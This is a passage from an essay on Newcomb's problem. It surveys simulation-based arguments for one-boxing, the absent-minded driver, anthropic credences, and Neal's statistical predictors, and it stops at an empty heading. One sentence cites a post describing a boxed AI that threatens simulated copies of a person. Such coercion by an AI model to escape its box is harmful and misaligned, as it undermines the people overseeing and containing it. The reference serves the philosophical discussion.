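A chooser who tosses a fair coin wins $500,500 on average, and each extra percentage point in the probability of one-boxing adds $9,990, so the best choice is to one-box with certainty (*p* = 1). With a fair coin, the predictor is right only half the time, but the chooser gains nothing on average from its mistakes. The two-boxer's argument still applies, because once the box is closed, every toss that comes up "one box" costs the chooser $1,000.

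The calculation also shows that quantum randomness in the brain need not make prediction impossible, as some readers thought it would. The predictor needs only the probabilities, which it could calculate if it knew the brain's quantum state. Aaronson acknowledged that it might not be able to learn that state, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly.

### How much of a person the predictor must copy

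A commenter called Wolfgang quickly objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes someone takes, not her feelings or anything else she does, so a model of a small part of her brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that she could base her choice on any feelings or memories she liked, so a predictor that can forecast the choice can forecast those too. A second commenter doubted this, arguing that people have limited powers of computation and that it isn't reasonable to suppose they can base a decision on any arbitrary aspect of their experience.

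Aaronson then stated the claim more carefully. The predictor needs only enough power to forecast how many boxes the chooser will take and anything else that might affect the choice. He thought this meant that the predictor creates another instance of the chooser, at least for the moment of decision, and that anyone thinking about something relevant to the boxes should be unsure whether the thoughts are her own or the predictor's. He admitted that this becomes metaphysically strange.

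Even the careful version relies on the assumption that a predictor must model whatever a chooser could consult. A predictor that can tell that a particular person won't think about summer camp can leave the camp out. It still has to model whatever makes her ignore the camp, but that may be quite simple. Someone who has defended two-boxing in print for twenty years will probably take both boxes, and a stranger who had read their work could predict this. Wolfgang made a similar point when he joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

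When Wolfgang repeated the joke in a comment under the lecture notes, Aaronson took it seriously. If everyone became a one-boxer, he wrote, predictors might grow lazy and always put the million in. Choosers would then do better by taking both boxes, predictors would become stricter, and the share of two-boxers would eventually reach an equilibrium. The predictor in this model receives a noisy signal of whether each person is a one-boxer or a two-boxer and doesn't need to simulate anyone, so the model fits badly with the claim that prediction is you-complete.

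A student made the same point during *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, saying that a limited set of data would probably predict people very well most of the time. Aaronson agreed. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. He couldn't beat it himself, despite knowing how it worked. It did no better than chance against one student, who said he "just used his free will". Earlier in the lecture, Aaronson had said that a predictor with 90 percent accuracy would still produce a paradox. These remarks narrow his argument considerably, because EDT recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005 for both one-boxers and two-boxers, and crude statistics might achieve that without creating a copy of anybody. The simulation argument is strong only against a predictor that is right even about people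 who decide for strange and private reasons.

### Later versions

The lecture mostly repeats the 2005 argument but replaces the summer camp with the letters in a first-grade teacher's name. One change came from a student who noticed that a machine able to simulate one person could presumably simulate others, and would then be several people at once. Aaronson replied that the machine creates a copy of you but need not be identical to you, so its task is "you-hard" rather than "you-complete". In computer science, a problem that is hard for a class is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and may be more difficult.

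Another student proposed getting such a machine and doing the opposite of what it predicted. Aaronson agreed that this would defeat the predictor, but said the chooser doesn't have a copy of its computer. The student called this a monopoly on prediction. Aaronson accepted the description because the problem stipulates such a being. Later, however, cousin_it dismissed the same possibility as beyond mathematics. When the class voted, nine chose one box, one chose both and nine called the question meaningless, though many people voted twice. Aaronson said he agreed with both the one-boxers and those who called the question meaningless.

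Later in the lecture, Aaronson asked whether anyone could copy a brain even in principle. Copying seems possible if the information that drives a person's choices is stored in large-scale features such as synapse strengths. If some of it is stored in microscopic quantum states, it might be possible to move it but not to copy it. Aaronson regarded this as an empirical question, and he returned to the physics of copying and predicting brains in a 2013 essay, "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine". If nobody can copy a brain well enough, the predictor in the 2005 post could not exist. Less exact predictors still could, and they would pose Newcomb's problem without giving the chooser any reason to think she is a simulation.

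Aaronson had asked his readers to tell him if someone else had already thought of his solution. Some accounts trace the idea to Christopher Langan in 1989. Stuart (2021), in *Outside the Box*, says three people proposed it independently: Aaronson (citing the 2013 essay), the physicist David Deutsch, and the University of Toronto statistician and computer scientist Radford Neal. In his account, an accurate forecast would require a complex simulation, and a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences indistinguishable from the original's. Because the simulation determines what is in the box, the chooser should always assume that she is the simulation. That assumption is stronger than the argument requires, since Aaronson's chooser only has to be unsure whether she is the simulation.

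Stuart cites Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which is mainly about anthropic reasoning, the study of what people should infer from the fact that they exist and observe what they do. Neal's rule is to take account of every detail one remembers, but only as evidence that somebody with those memories exists. He deliberately leaves out information about which observer one is. A simulated chooser can't tell whether she is the simulation or the original by remembering more, since both have the same memories. For the same reason, the rule doesn't by itself determine how likely she is to be the simulation. In cosmology, Neal largely avoids such cases by considering only universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with identical memories, but a predictor that runs a perfect simulation produces such a pair. Neal also warns that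 pushing thought experiments to extremes has produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere. He returned to Newcomb's problem in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a short web article that links to Aaronson's post, replaces the human chooser with an automaton programmed to collect as many puppies as possible in a fully deterministic set-up. If the predictor expects the automaton to open both boxes, each contains one puppy. If it expects the automaton to open only box A, that box contains three and box B still contains one. So the automaton gets two puppies by opening both boxes and three by opening only box A.

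Before filling the boxes, the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the automaton to forecast its choice. The original and the simulation have the same program and inputs. Neither can know which it is, because then they would have different information and the simulation would not be perfect. Each must therefore allow that the boxes may still be empty and that its own choice will determine how they are filled, so both open only box A. This version does not need Aaronson's definition of "you" or his claim about memories. But it assumes that the predictor uses a simulation, and a predictor that knew the automaton's program might find a quicker way to forecast the choice.

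### Critch and the location of a decision

In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, Andrew Critch was less interested in showing that one-boxing pays than in finding the mistake in the argument for two-boxing. He compared this to knowing where a program's bug is, rather than just knowing that the program doesn't run, and he thought most one-boxers had never looked for the mistake. In his view, the mistake is the chooser's certainty that she is facing the boxes in real life. It might instead be yesterday, with the predictor imagining her while deciding how much money to put in.

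He makes the case with transparent boxes, where two-boxing is most tempting. A full box means that his predictor forecasts one-boxing, and an empty box means that it forecasts two-boxing. The predictor keeps its forecasts accurate by never showing people a box whose forecast they would defy, even if that means not offering them the game. Under these rules, each of the four possible policies has different consequences.

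| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | What an accurate predictor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Only fill the box; the chooser gets $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Either fill it or leave it empty |
| Take both | Take both | Only leave it empty; the chooser gets $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Neither, so it can't offer the game |

Critch recommends taking one box even after seeing that it is empty. Only the policy in the first row guarantees the million, though following it sounds absurd if the empty box is real. If the predictor is only imagining the chooser, refusing the $1,000 shows the predictor that leaving the box empty would be a mistake, so the scene never takes place in reality.

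Critch also thinks that small doubts about the predictor make little difference. Suppose it is perfect 10 percent of the time and fills the box at random otherwise. A policy of one-boxing then raises the expected prize by $100,000 (10 percent of $1,000,000) and costs at most $1,000. Critch writes that he spent a lot of time in high school vividly imagining that he didn't know whether he was real or imagined, until the temptation to take both boxes went away. He puts the chance of being real at 50 percent. He sees the same structure in ordinary cases where one person decides whether to trust another.

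The obvious objection is that the predictor may not need a conscious model. A chooser who knows that she is conscious would then know that she isn't the model. Aaronson's definition rules this out by stipulation, because anything that predicts her behaviour counts as her, with or without experiences. Critch tries to answer it with an argument. Suppose that the chooser follows this rule:

*If I am conscious, take both boxes. If not, take one.*

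If the predictor's unconscious model answered the test truthfully, it would take one box. The predictor would then fill the box, and the conscious chooser would take both and leave with $1,001,000. But that would make the forecast wrong, and the predictor is supposed to be accurate. So the model must act as if it were conscious and take both boxes, the predictor must forecast two-boxing, and the chooser gets $1,000. Critch concludes that part of the chooser's mind may know that she is conscious, but that the part that makes the decision can't act on that knowledge as if it revealed whether she is in the simulation.

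This seems right as an argument about which rules pay. A program could try the same trick by checking the computer's clock and taking both boxes only on the day of the real game, but a competent predictor would set the clock forward before running it. In general, any fact about the chooser that could help her take the extra $1,000 at the right moment must influence what she does, so an accurate forecast has to take it into account.

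Critch set out to show that certainty of being real is a fallacy, and it is less clear that the argument shows this. If the chooser has experiences and the model has none, then she isn't the model, and the accuracy of the forecast gives her no reason to doubt that. Critch has shown only that her certainty doesn't help her outwit the predictor. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still take both boxes, since she is certain that her own choice comes after the box was filled. To persuade her to take one box, Critch has to say that the uncertainty belongs to her decision algorithm, which runs in two places, and not to her. That is a different claim from Aaronson's. It means she has to choose on behalf of every place where the algorithm runs, including places where she knows she is not.

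The predictor might also handle the rule without containing anything that mistakes itself for the chooser or wonders where it is. For example, someone who read the rule on paper and knew that the chooser was conscious could cross out the second sentence and forecast two boxes.

Stuart reports a more exotic case from Patrick Hayden, a physicist at Stanford, and his student Noah Shutty. It uses counterfactual quantum computation, a way of inferring the result of a computation without performing it. The idea grew out of a thought experiment in which a physicist finds out whether a bomb works without setting it off. Hayden argues that a predictor could, in principle, use this method to learn what a simulation of the chooser would do without creating a conscious copy. The chooser could then be sure that she was the original, and the two-boxer's argument would apply again. A one-boxer would need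 a reason that didn't depend on the chance of being the simulation.

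## Testing the simulation argument: probabilities, copies and motives

Aaronson and Critch tried to persuade a causal decision theorist to take one box by making her doubt that she is the real chooser. For the argument to work, she has to think it likely enough that she is the simulation to justify giving up $1,000, and she has to want the real chooser to get the money even if she is the simulation.

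### What a causal decision theorist has to assume

A mathematics student set out the argument explicitly in the LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. The post assumes that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, for much the same reason Aaronson gave, and that an agent who knew she was simulated would try to enrich her real counterpart. The student was less sure of the second assumption and admitted that the theory might fail there.

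Let *s* be the chooser's credence (her degree of belief) that she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box, and the real person ends up $1,000,000 richer. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when

1,000,000 × *s* > 1,000 × (1 − *s*)

This holds when *s* is above 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1 percent.

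The student's chooser has a credence of 50 percent. She also gives even odds to each choice the other instance might make, which leads to these expected payoffs for the real person:

| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Take both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

The gap between the two averages does not depend on assuming even odds for the other instance's choice. That assumption is strange, because a good simulation and its original nearly always choose alike. If the chooser is instead 99 percent sure that the other instance takes one box, the averages become $995,005 and $495,505, and the gap is still $499,500. The gap is also the same if she is 99 percent sure that the other instance takes both.

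This argument for one-boxing differs from EDT's. At a credence of 50 percent, the simulation argument favours taking one box for any small prize below $1,000,000. An EDT agent facing a 99 percent accurate predictor would take both boxes if the small prize exceeded $980,000.

Some readers objected that a theory in which a choice affects an earlier forecast is no longer CDT. The student answered that all the causation runs forward, from the simulated choice to the forecast. The chooser does not know which choice is hers. This is self-locating uncertainty, or not knowing which of several indistinguishable instances of yourself you are. A person can have it even if she knows everything about how the instances are arranged.

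One commenter thought this was no stranger than ordinary ignorance. Someone may know that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild, or she may have to act without knowing whether a colleague has already made a decision that her act could influence. CDT handles such cases without difficulty, and the commenter saw no reason why Newcomb's problem should be different.

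One difference, though, is that the chooser has to doubt something the problem states as a fact. *Omega lies*, another LessWrong post, points out that a simulated chooser hears that Omega has already made its decision, which is not yet true. A commenter suggested that Omega could stay honest by telling the chooser that either it is simulating her now or this is reality and it has already predicted her response. But that announcement might change her priorities. Another reader thought that someone with an even chance of ceasing to exist once she answers would try to keep Omega from getting its answer.

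### How likely she is to be the simulation

If there is one real chooser and one simulation, and nothing tells them apart, the natural credence in being the simulation is 50 percent. But the chooser may not know whether the predictor simulates anyone. Let *q* be her credence that it runs one simulation she couldn't distinguish from herself. Two rules from anthropic reasoning then give slightly different values of *s*.

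The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each situation by the expected number of instances in it. There is one real chooser and an average of *q* simulated ones, so *s* = *q*/(1 + *q*). The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in its simplest form, keeps the probability of each possible history unchanged and divides it equally among the instances in that history, so *s* = *q*/2. One-boxing is the better choice under SIA when *q* is above 1 in 1,000, and under SSA when it is above 2 in 1,001. Someone who thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that this predictor's method involves simulating her should take one box under either rule, provided she wants the real person to have the money.

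Running more simulations doesn't strengthen the case for one-boxing. Suppose the predictor runs nine and picks one at random to determine the contents of the box. The chooser is now 90 percent likely to be simulated, but each simulated choice has only a 1 in 9 chance of being the one picked. One-boxing therefore has an expected gain of $100,000 and an expected cost of $100, the same ratio of 1,000 to 1 as with a single simulation at 50 percent. Treating all nine simulations as decisive would overstate the gain ninefold.

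The predictor might also run one simulation and use the result for a million identical real choosers. Then *s* is about one in a million, far below 1 in 1,001. But the simulated choice now determines the contents of a million boxes, so a chooser who cares about all the real players should still take one box. The threshold of 1 in 1,001 applies when one simulated choice determines the contents of one real box. In other cases the chooser has to consider both the number of instances and how much each one controls.

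### The absent-minded driver

Economists have studied a similar problem that has no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has passed the other. Wei Dai later brought the problem to LessWrong in *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

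If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep going, which pays 1. Once he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, and exiting seems to be worth 2. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, yet he wants to abandon his plan.

Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff is

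4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A coin toss at each intersection would give him 1.25.

Suppose he is following this plan and reaches an intersection. On three typical trips he reaches the first intersection three times and the second twice, so he assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second.

| | At the first (3/5) | At the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
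|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The 2 in the lower row assumes that he follows his plan at the second intersection, where he exits with probability 1/3. Exiting and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The causal calculation at the intersection therefore supports the same plan as the calculation in the bar, but it gives the trip a different value. At the intersection he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop playing, which seemed fair in the bar, because his beliefs now count the longer trips twice.

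The agreement depends on the driver treating his choice at the other intersection as fixed. Suppose instead he assumes that the probability he chooses now will also apply at any later intersection. If he had planned to continue with probability 2/3, and kept the same beliefs about where he is, he would now want to switch to 1/3. The only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

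Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there. In a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why a driver should assume that a change of mind happens only once when he will soon face identical circumstances. They think it can be reasonable to assume either that it happens once or that it will recur, and that the description of the problem doesn't settle which assumption to use.

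For a strict causal decision theorist, Aumann and his colleagues have the better case, since nothing the driver does now causes him to choose the same way later. But it is odd to get the right answer by ignoring that the two choices will come from the same reasoning. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, calls the driver's analysis consistent in ignoring that correlation, and thinks the best policy should not need a second, longer derivation at the intersection.

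### A general result for agents without memory

The agreement in the driver's case is an instance of a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). A memoryless Cartesian environment is a model in which the agent passes through a series of situations and chooses each act using only what it observes at that moment. Under UDT, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation. Taylor proved that every act in that policy is also consistent with CDT, as long as the agent weights its credences by the number of instances.

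To apply CDT to a policy, consider an act *a* and every situation *x* that looks the same to the agent, and add up

Σ F(*x*) × Q(*x*, *a*)

Here F(*x*) is the number of times the agent should expect to be in *x* under the policy. Q(*x*, *a*) is the expected utility of doing *a* this once and following the policy everywhere else. CDT with SIA credences endorses the policy if every act the policy ever uses gives the highest available sum.

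The proof considers a small change in the policy, in which the agent does *a* slightly more often and *b* slightly less often whenever it makes a given observation. To a first approximation, this changes total expected utility in proportion to the difference between the two sums. If the sum for *a* were higher, the change would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best. For the driver, F is 1 at the first intersection and 2/3 at the second. Continuing gains 2 at the first and loses 3 at the second. Weighted by F, the gain and loss cancel (1 × 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0), so no small change helps. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result for finite decision problems.

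In Newcomb's problem, the simulated and real situations each occur once and look the same to the chooser. Summed over both situations, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so CDT recommends one-boxing, which is the best policy.

The theorem doesn't hold in the other direction, because CDT can also endorse bad policies. Wei Dai gave an example in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski. The example changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. If the driver always exits, any intersection he reaches must be the first, and if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. CDT therefore tells him to keep exiting and get 1, although he would get 2 by always continuing. Wei Dai thought this made the theory look crazy. The flaw doesn't affect the simulation argument for the ordinary Newcomb problem, where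 one-boxing is better whatever the other instance does.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs a different rule for credences. Caspar Oesterheld argued in a comment on Taylor's post that the best policy is also consistent with EDT if the agent uses SSA. An EDT driver already treats his choice as evidence about both intersections. If he also used SIA, he would count the longer trips twice and continue with a probability of about 0.53. Whether SIA or SSA gives good results thus depends on the decision theory, which makes it harder to settle the value of *s* before choosing one.

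Demski applied the same approach to the transparent Newcomb problem. In his version, the small box holds $100 and the large one may hold $1,000. Omega simulates the chooser looking at two full boxes. If the simulated chooser takes only the large box, Omega fills that box for the real chooser. If she takes both, Omega leaves it empty.

If her policy is to take both boxes when she sees that they are full, the real chooser never sees a full large box, so anyone who does must be the simulation. She can get the real person a full box by leaving the $100, so under CDT she should leave it. If her policy is instead to leave the $100, the real and simulated choosers each see two full boxes once, so her credence that she is simulated is 50 percent. Leaving the $100 gains the real person $900 if she is simulated, assuming that the real person would take both boxes on finding the large one empty, and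 costs $100 if she is real. Under CDT she should again leave it. This reasoning requires her to doubt that the money in front of her is real. Demski later stopped endorsing the general direction of his post but stood by most of its specific observations.

### Whose money the simulated chooser wants

All these calculations assume that the simulated chooser wants the real person to be rich. Suppose she wants money for herself instead. If Omega will shut the simulation down as soon as she chooses, her choice can benefit her only if she is real, and then taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If the simulation will live on and can spend simulated money, taking both still pays $1,000 more, because her own box is already full or empty. In both cases, a selfish CDT agent takes both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation.

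A little concern for the other person is enough to reverse this. Let *w* be the value she puts on a dollar for the real person while simulated, compared with a dollar for herself while real. If simulated money is worthless to her, one-boxing wins when

1,000,000 × *s* × *w* > 1,000 × (1 − *s*)

At a credence of 50 percent, *w* only has to be above 0.001. Few people would care that little about someone with their own memories and plans. But a decision theory is supposed to work for any preferences, including completely selfish ones, so CDT can't require *w* to be high enough.

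Some defenders reply that selfishness, properly understood, already includes the real person. The simulation has the same memories and character apart from the last few seconds, so "what is best for me" should mean what is best for anyone with that identity. A critic on LessWrong answered that he cared about continuity and would object to being thrown into the sun and then simulated down to the last atom. Both attitudes seem coherent, and nothing in CDT favours either. Selfishness can also make people vulnerable to threats if they are unsure whether they are simulated. Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post "The AI in a box boxes you" describes such a threat, made against simulated copies.

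Under CDT, even an unselfish agent can end up taking both boxes. Suppose the boxes hold paperclips and the agent wants as many real paperclips as possible. A simulated copy has the same goal, so under CDT both take one box. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Omega could instead simulate an agent with the same decision algorithm but a different utility function, such as one that values only its own future pleasure. If the real agent knows this, it can tell from its own goals that it isn't the simulation, so under CDT it takes both boxes. The simulation also takes both, for selfish reasons, so Omega predicts correctly and leaves the large box empty.

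Another commenter replied that the agent knows only that Omega always predicts correctly, so it may as well assume that Omega simulates it perfectly. This may be a sensible guess for an agent that knows nothing about Omega's method. It doesn't help an agent that has learned how Omega works, even though that agent faces the same payoffs and an equally accurate prediction.

### Which processes count as copies

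A CDT agent also needs some way to find its copies in the world. A commenter on *Omega lies* doubted that anyone knew how to design an agent that could do this, even in principle. It is unclear why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction made by other means does not. Some simulations are imprecise, and some run in encrypted form, so nobody who inspects the computer can recognise what it is computing.

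Taylor's theorem doesn't answer this question, because whoever applies it must first decide what counts as an instance of the agent. Someone who models Newcomb's problem in her way has to treat Omega's simulation as a copy of the agent. The recommendation can depend on that decision. The agent takes one box if the simulation counts as a copy, but both if it counts as part of the machinery that fills the boxes.

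One could count only conscious models as simulations of the agent, but then the right number of boxes to take would depend on whether the predictor's model is conscious, even when that affects neither its accuracy nor the payoffs. A broader test would count anything whose output depends on the agent's reasoning. This fits the payoffs better, but it includes processes that the agent could not possibly be, and it moves away from the idea that she might be the simulation.

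Wei Dai's theory tries to avoid a separate search for copies by estimating how strongly each process is logically correlated with the agent. A reader of *Omega lies* objected that nobody knows how to make those estimates either. The reply was that any capable agent has to reason about unproved mathematical facts, for example when it decides whether to look for a faster algorithm. CDT would need both that ability and a way of finding copies.

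### Carlsmith's case against the rescue

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that "identity crises" cannot save CDT. He accepted that they might lead a causal decision theorist to one-box if both instances cared only about the real person. His first objection was that they might not, for the reasons above.

His second concerned the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player may well be unsure which of the two he is, but since each wants money only for himself, CDT still tells both to defect. Carlsmith finds this crazy and considers the case one of the strongest reasons to reject CDT. Removing the uncertainty, for example by giving one player a blue hat and the other a red one, or by giving them different goals, doesn't change his verdict. He thinks they should cooperate as long as their choices remain closely enough correlated and cooperation pays enough.

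This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the simulation argument to vindicate CDT in general, but less so for someone who only wants a reason to take one box when the predictor simulates people. A committed causal decision theorist will accept defecting against the copy, just as most accept two-boxing.

Carlsmith also doubted that uncertainty about being simulated explains why one-boxing appeals to him. He imagined practising with Monopoly money for as long as he liked. Whenever he takes only the opaque box, it is full, and whenever he takes both boxes, it is empty, even if he changes his mind at the last moment or takes hallucinogens first. When he then plays for real money, he expects to get a million by taking one box and a thousand by taking both, without thinking about simulations. This is evidence about what persuades him, but an argument can be sound even if it differs from the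 intuition that first led someone to its conclusion. He conceded that a predictor would probably need a very detailed model to predict such erratic choices.

His remaining objection was that a predictor might forecast the chooser's decision from her genes, or from watching many people like her. There would then be no simulation that she could be, and *s* would be zero.

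## When the predictor does not simulate the chooser

A chooser may expect the opaque box to hold the million if she takes only that box and nothing if she takes both, even when the predictor contains no copy of her. Radford Neal, who had put forward the simulation argument in 2006, examines such predictors in *When to take one box, when to take two*. He argues that causal decision theory (CDT) always gives the right answer, which is to take both boxes if the prediction is statistical and one if it comes from simulating the chooser's thoughts.

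### A predictor that needs no new technology

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), has called Newcomb's problem a science-fiction situation that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could set it up today. The predictor would group people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups differ on average in almost everything, so they probably differ in how often they take one box. A fact can help the predictor even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height, for example, is a clue to a person's sex, which might matter.

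Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to group A, where 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent belong to group B, where 55 percent do. A predictor that forecasts whatever most of a person's group does is correct for 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 13.9 percent of A, which makes it correct for 77.0 percent of each.

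Neal invented these proportions. Two other invented examples give accuracies of 70.7 and 94.1 percent, the second because all the one-boxers belong to a small group that the predictor can identify. Real proportions would be hard to collect, since what people say about a hypothetical game is a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Neal's predictor therefore lies to a sample of people, telling them that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy. It perhaps bribes others to vouch for this, then watches what the sample does. If the results would support the stated accuracy, the real games can begin. If not, the predictor tries a lower figure on new people. Neal thinks some figure above 50 percent would probably hold up, though it is conceivable that none would.

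The closest thing to real data comes from the 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 participants that a program had studied their earlier answers in a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas, and that it had correctly predicted 92 percent of one-boxers and 83 percent of two-boxers. No such program existed, but they later found a simple rule that would have used those answers to classify 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers correctly. Neal warns that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose it using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Still, with the standard payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate.

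### Whether the chooser can believe the accuracy applies to her

EDT uses the chooser's own probabilities, given everything she knows, including her memories and how her deliberation has gone, so a predictor's good record with other people is not enough. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing she knows should change her probability that the forecast matches her choice.

He shows how easily this can fail with a story that Viger and colleagues wrote to mock two-boxers. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she knew that philosophy students nearly always take both, so she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. She was in much the same position as someone looking into a transparent box, and under EDT she should also have taken both.

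The same thing happens to a member of group A who knows her group and the predictor's method. Her box has a 13.9 percent chance of being full whatever she does. If the groups depend on something like brain volume, however, she may not know which one she is in, and then her choice is a clue. Taking one box makes it 73.3 percent likely that she belongs to B, so the chance of a full box is

0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

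If she takes both boxes, the probability that she belongs to A is 89.4 percent, and the probability that the box is empty is again 77.0 percent. Her own probabilities match the predictor's record exactly.

She might instead know her group but have little idea how its members choose. Neal calculates how accurate she should expect the predictor to be for her if its overall accuracy is 70 percent. If the two groups are the same size and she has no other information to tell them apart, the answer is still 70 percent. If one group contains 80 percent of people, the answer is 71.7 percent for its members and 63.1 percent for everyone else.

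Private knowledge is a bigger threat, because the chooser may have developed a headache while thinking, or hit on an argument for two boxes that seems unusually clever, and conclude that the predictor's record doesn't apply to someone like her. In one of Neal's calculations, a chooser with a private trait that only 20 percent of people share should put the predictor's accuracy at 56.2 percent. The predictor can limit such doubts by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow.

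Neal counts these departures from 70 percent as failures of his condition, but the condition is stricter than necessary, because EDT recommends one box whenever the probability of a full box is over 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In the least favourable of his examples, the forecast is right with probability 0.769 if the chooser takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. The probability of a full box is therefore 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, a difference of 0.056, so EDT still recommends one box. EDT and CDT can thus conflict even when the chooser knows a good deal about herself, but not when she is convinced that she is unlike anybody in the predictor's records.

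### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem

After arguing that such a game is possible, Neal tries to persuade one-boxers to take both boxes. He starts with the smoking lesion, in the version where the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree too, using the tickle defence, because the agent's desire to smoke is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

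Neal then changes the lesion so that it makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that favors smoking. Everyone now wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The chooser's desire to smoke therefore can't show her beforehand whether she has the lesion, but her decision to smoke is evidence that she does, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke. He argues that if people who reason well turned out to get cancer more often than people who reason badly, hardly anyone would try to avoid cancer by reasoning badly.

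Ahmed considers this version absurd, since a lesion that makes people smoke would also have to work on those who have never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, so a lesion could not affect their choice of rule. That would require rational people never to make mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that they do.

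The next case is the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast serves everybody. The predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box. If the share is above half, it fills every opaque box, and if the share is below half, it leaves every one empty. Participants learn only that the share is either R or 1 − R. With R at 0.8, a typical participant who thinks 80 percent and 20 percent equally likely should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her probability that the boxes are full is

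(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore compares $800,000 for one box with $201,000 for both. CDT takes both, as usual.

| | 80 percent would take one box | 20 percent would take one box |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque boxes | All full | All empty |
| Each one-boxer gets | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Each two-boxer gets | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here one-boxers can't argue that two-boxers end up poorer. Within any population, either everyone finds a million or nobody does, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A one-boxer could revive the argument by pooling many populations of equal size, half with the million and half without, since one-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal accepts that comparisons across populations can favor one-boxers, but answers that nobody controls which population she belongs to. This is close to Lewis's reply that the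 two-boxers never had a million in front of them.

The last case is the standard problem with a statistical predictor. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, reading and ancestry. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time. It may use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the chooser doesn't know which it uses or how any of them relates to her choice. Neal thinks that if she learned the whole causal story, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the story was, so she should take both without learning it. He suspects that one-boxers go wrong because there are too many possible stories for anyone to picture them all, whereas the lesion case has only two.

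Ahmed rejects the inference from what the chooser should do when she knows the story to what she should do when she doesn't. Her act is evidence of what is in the box before she learns the story but not afterwards, so he sees nothing inconsistent in one-boxing before and two-boxing after. Treating this difference as irrelevant would assume that EDT is wrong.

The philosopher John Pollock's example of a paid genetic test illustrates this disagreement. A single gene influences both the choice and the forecast, and the chooser can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. She would take both boxes after either result, so Neal thinks she should take both now and keep the $500. EDT's advice depends on whether her decision to pay is evidence about her variant. If only people with the one-boxing variant would ever pay, then paying is evidence that the box is full, and an EDT agent pays. If paying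 is no evidence either way, half the boxes are full and the forecasts are 80 percent accurate, she expects $500,500 from buying the test and then taking both boxes, against $800,000 from taking one box at once. She would then refuse to learn her variant even for free. Both policies are hard to defend to someone who doesn't already accept EDT.

### Near-perfect forecasts and simulated thought

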